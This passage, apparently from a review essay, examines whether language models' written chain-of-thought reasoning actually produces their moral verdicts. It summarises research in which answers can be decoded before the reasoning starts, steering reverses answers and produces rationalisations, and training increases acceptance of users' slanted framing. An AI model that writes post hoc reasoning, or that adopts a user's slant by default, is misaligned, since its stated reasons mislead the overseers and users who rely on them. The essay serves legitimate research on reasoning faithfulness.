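Experts also have difficulty telling whether written reasoning produced an answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two specialists labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought on logic, facts, mathematics and biology. They judged about a third unfaithful, including 23% of those that ended in a correct answer, and attributed 42% of the unfaithful chains to post hoc reasoning. Nobody could observe the process that produced the answers, so the specialists relied on visible signs such as skipped steps. They agreed closely, partly through discussion, but they could have read the signs in the same way even if the signs were unreliable.

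### Decoding the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text a model has read. They recorded these numbers just before the reasoning began, then averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer with yes and with no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they predicted the answer to a new question from how closely its numbers aligned with this direction.

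They measured success by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was above 0.99 in all five models for social acceptability, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. The models apparently worked out many of the logical answers while writing, but information that predicted their social verdicts was present before they started.

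However, a verdict can be predictable before it is settled. Anyone can predict that a friend will condemn stealing from a charity before the friend has considered the question. Many of the social items are similarly easy (one is "keeping things clean"), so the numbers may reflect only how pleasant an action sounds, and the reasoning could still reach the same verdict independently.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction influenced the answer by adding it to the model's internal numbers as the model wrote, pushing it towards yes or no. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally large pushes in random directions. The reasoning sometimes changed to match the new answer. For example, a small Qwen model had called "telling on people" inappropriate, but after a push towards yes, it described the same behaviour as whistleblowing and approved of it.

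Such tidy rationalizations were a minority. In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, 47 drew a valid conclusion from false claims, and 40 made true claims but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Another 108 had both faults, which suggests that the pushes often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the pushes may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier commitment.

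The answers of the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, were much harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the model reversed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle more of their answers while writing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) supports this for mathematics. Reasoning models usually had no definite answer early in their chains of thought, and once they settled on one, later steps seemed to have no influence on it. The early part of a chain can therefore produce the answer, while the rest merely supports it. It is unknown when models settle on an answer in a chain about a moral dilemma.

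Whether a model's written reasoning produces its verdict may depend on how confident the model is before it reasons. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured small models' confidence from the probabilities they gave to each answer before reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons against the alternatives and more often ended up supporting its original answer. Reasoning did little to correct answers that were confident but wrong. Haidt similarly expects private reasoning to override mainly weak intuitions. If moral cases work the same way, reasoning is most likely to remove a frame's influence when the wording has left the model unsure.

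Jo's experiment shows that a model's first answer can persist despite reasoning. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. It answered correctly once in 105 replies with thinking off and nine times in 105 with thinking on. An earlier run suggested a much larger benefit from thinking because many chains of thought hit a length limit before reaching an answer and weren't counted as wrong. Most of that benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit.

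Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers. Just before Qwen gave its recommendation, this tool predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six replies in which Qwen went on to write "drive". Jo suggests that Qwen initially leaned towards walking and that longer reasoning occasionally overrode this. But predicting "walk" when Qwen was about to write "drive" could also mean that the tool detects something other than the decision. The tool's results also depended on how the question was worded. When Qwen had already begun to write its answer and the tool could inspect it, the tool identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, and in 2 of 16 if the question was open.

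### Swapping the reasoning between two wordings

None of these tests shows whether reasoning passes a frame's influence on to the verdict. An experimenter could find out by taking the reasoning a model wrote under one wording, deleting any statement of the verdict, and placing it after the other wording. Suppose the model then chose the certain programme at these rates:

| Wording of the problem | Reasoning written for "lives saved" | Reasoning written for "deaths" |
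|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 80% | 35% |
| Deaths | 75% | 30% |

When the model keeps its own reasoning, the framing gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points. Swapping the reasoning changes the rate by 45 points, while swapping the problem changes it by only 5. In this invented case, the reasoning determines the verdict and accounts for nearly all of the framing effect. If swapping the reasoning changed the rate by 5 points and swapping the problem changed it by 45, the reasoning would be largely post hoc.

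The test needs a control, because a model may treat an argument copied from another response differently from its own. The experimenter could first swap two pieces of reasoning written for the same wording and check that the verdicts change little.

### Whether thinking changes the theory more than the verdict

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur also asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its verdict. The six options included utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Turning thinking on changed a model's most common choice of theory in 9% of scenarios for Claude, 10% for Gemini, 11% for GPT-5.5, 15% for Qwen and 19% for DeepSeek. Verdicts changed in only 1% to 9% of scenarios.

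Chance could produce much of this difference. Even within one mode, a model's three answers named different theories in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Suppose that in some scenarios a model picks between two theories by coin toss. Three answers will then include both theories 75% of the time and, as with evenly split verdicts, the majorities in two sets of three will differ half the time. If the theory varies within a set in 22 scenarios, the expected number of accidental changes between sets is

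22 × 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 15

For a model whose theory varies in only four scenarios, the figure is about 3. Both figures would be lower if the odds were less even. Chance could therefore account for most of the changes in a model whose labels vary a lot, but probably not in one whose labels are steady.

The contrast with verdicts is weaker still. Within a single mode, theories were less stable than verdicts, which varied in at most seven scenarios. We would expect theories to change more often than verdicts even if thinking had no effect, because a model has six theories to choose from but only two verdicts, and utilitarian and deontological arguments often support the same verdict.

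Madur released all the responses, so anyone could check this by comparing how often two answers name different theories when both come from the same mode and when one comes from each mode. Only the amount by which the second rate exceeds the first would be an effect of thinking.

Even a real change of theory would not show that the theory determined the verdict. The label is only the model's own description of its reasons, given after the verdict. Madur searched the reasoning for terms typical of each theory and found that the most frequent ones matched the label at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. The match was 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude, but only 25 of Claude's 286 texts contained any such terms. A good match means that the label summarizes the reasoning fairly, but the model could still have written that reasoning to justify a verdict it had already reached.

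### Reasons written before and after a verdict

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, had models either reason step by step before deciding or decide first and then explain. The models had to choose whom to save in 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. The people varied in number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and half deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

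Models wrote more deontological reasoning before the decision and more consequentialist explanations after it, so an explanation requested afterwards is a poor guide to what a model would have written while deciding. This matters for experiments that ask for the verdict first, including Madur's with thinking off.

The result is what we might expect if the later explanations are post hoc. A model that is still choosing between saving a boy and an elderly man may write that both lives count equally. Once it has chosen the boy, the choice is easier to justify by the years he has left to live. But the two orders may also have led to different decisions, which would change the reasons given, since some types of reason, such as saving the strong or saving the vulnerable, are closely tied to a choice. Comparing only the dilemmas in which both orders produced the same decision would remove this complication.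 It would not show that the earlier reasoning was faithful, since a model can also settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked instead for justifications that did not fit the choice. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that could save his wife. Another model scored each response on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% of people's. Telling models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

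The models' justifications broadly aligned with their choices, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that scored lower. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. They propose that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, and they describe this as an inference from correlations.

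If a justification doesn't support the choice, that is good evidence that something else determined the choice. But it is hard to score a choice by stage, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, and a person at any stage can decide to steal the drug in the Heinz dilemma or refuse to. So a principled argument for a choice scored as conventional may be coherent. The mismatch between justifications and choices was smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which might mean that training in reasoning ties the two more closely together. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the reasoning produced the choice, because a skilled advocate can also write arguments that fit a conclusion chosen in advance.

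### Rewarding a model for good arguments

If poor arguments were the problem, training a model to argue better should improve its verdicts. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with a small Gemma-4 model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both competing duties. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, writing eight responses for each. Each response contained some thinking followed by a visible answer.

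The model then judged which answer in every pair was better argued. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its preference depended on the order. Training made answers like the winners more likely and penalized length. The researchers applied this training only to the words of the visible answer and "masked" the thinking, but the thinking could still change because the same network produces both.

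The trained model used "must" and "should" much more often. On ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables (53.4% correct, down from 56.5%), and it more often accepted the slant of users' personal stories.

The trained model accepted the user's framing more often when its thinking was longer. Each additional 100 words of thinking multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.48 (95% interval 1.39 to 1.57), which would raise its average rate of 7.5% to about 11%. The original model (0.98) and a version trained without masking (0.99) showed no such relationship.

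This is a correlation in a single training run, so it doesn't show that extra thinking caused the acceptance. Some stories may have prompted both. The same stories produced no such pattern in the original model, but training could have changed which ones it thought about at length. The measure is also uncertain because each model scored its own replies. By its own scoring, the trained model accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of replies, while a larger judge put the rate at 59%. Both sets of scores showed that training had increased the rate. An experimenter could test for causation by capping the thinking at different lengths on the same stories.

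The paper suggests that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them from the most readily available premises, which are the user's. The training material may have encouraged this because each dilemma came with its facts already fixed, so the model had no incentive to check whether the narrator had described the situation fairly. More thinking would then let the model build further on the user's account.

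Masking probably isn't the whole explanation. The version trained without masking produced longer reasoning on average and accepted users' framing even more often, although its longer chains of reasoning were no worse than its shorter ones. Decisiveness may matter more. When the researchers gave the original model four worked examples chosen for each test, without any training, it changed its verdict with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time but accepted the user's framing in 29% of replies.

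If the paper's explanation is right, the trained model's thinking could be entirely faithful, with the model starting from the user's slant and reasoning from it to a verdict. Alternatively, the model may adopt the slant as soon as it reads the story and use the thinking to elaborate on it. After training with masking, the thinking and the visible answers shared fewer words, which might mean that the answers depended less on the thinking, although two texts can make the same argument with few words in common.
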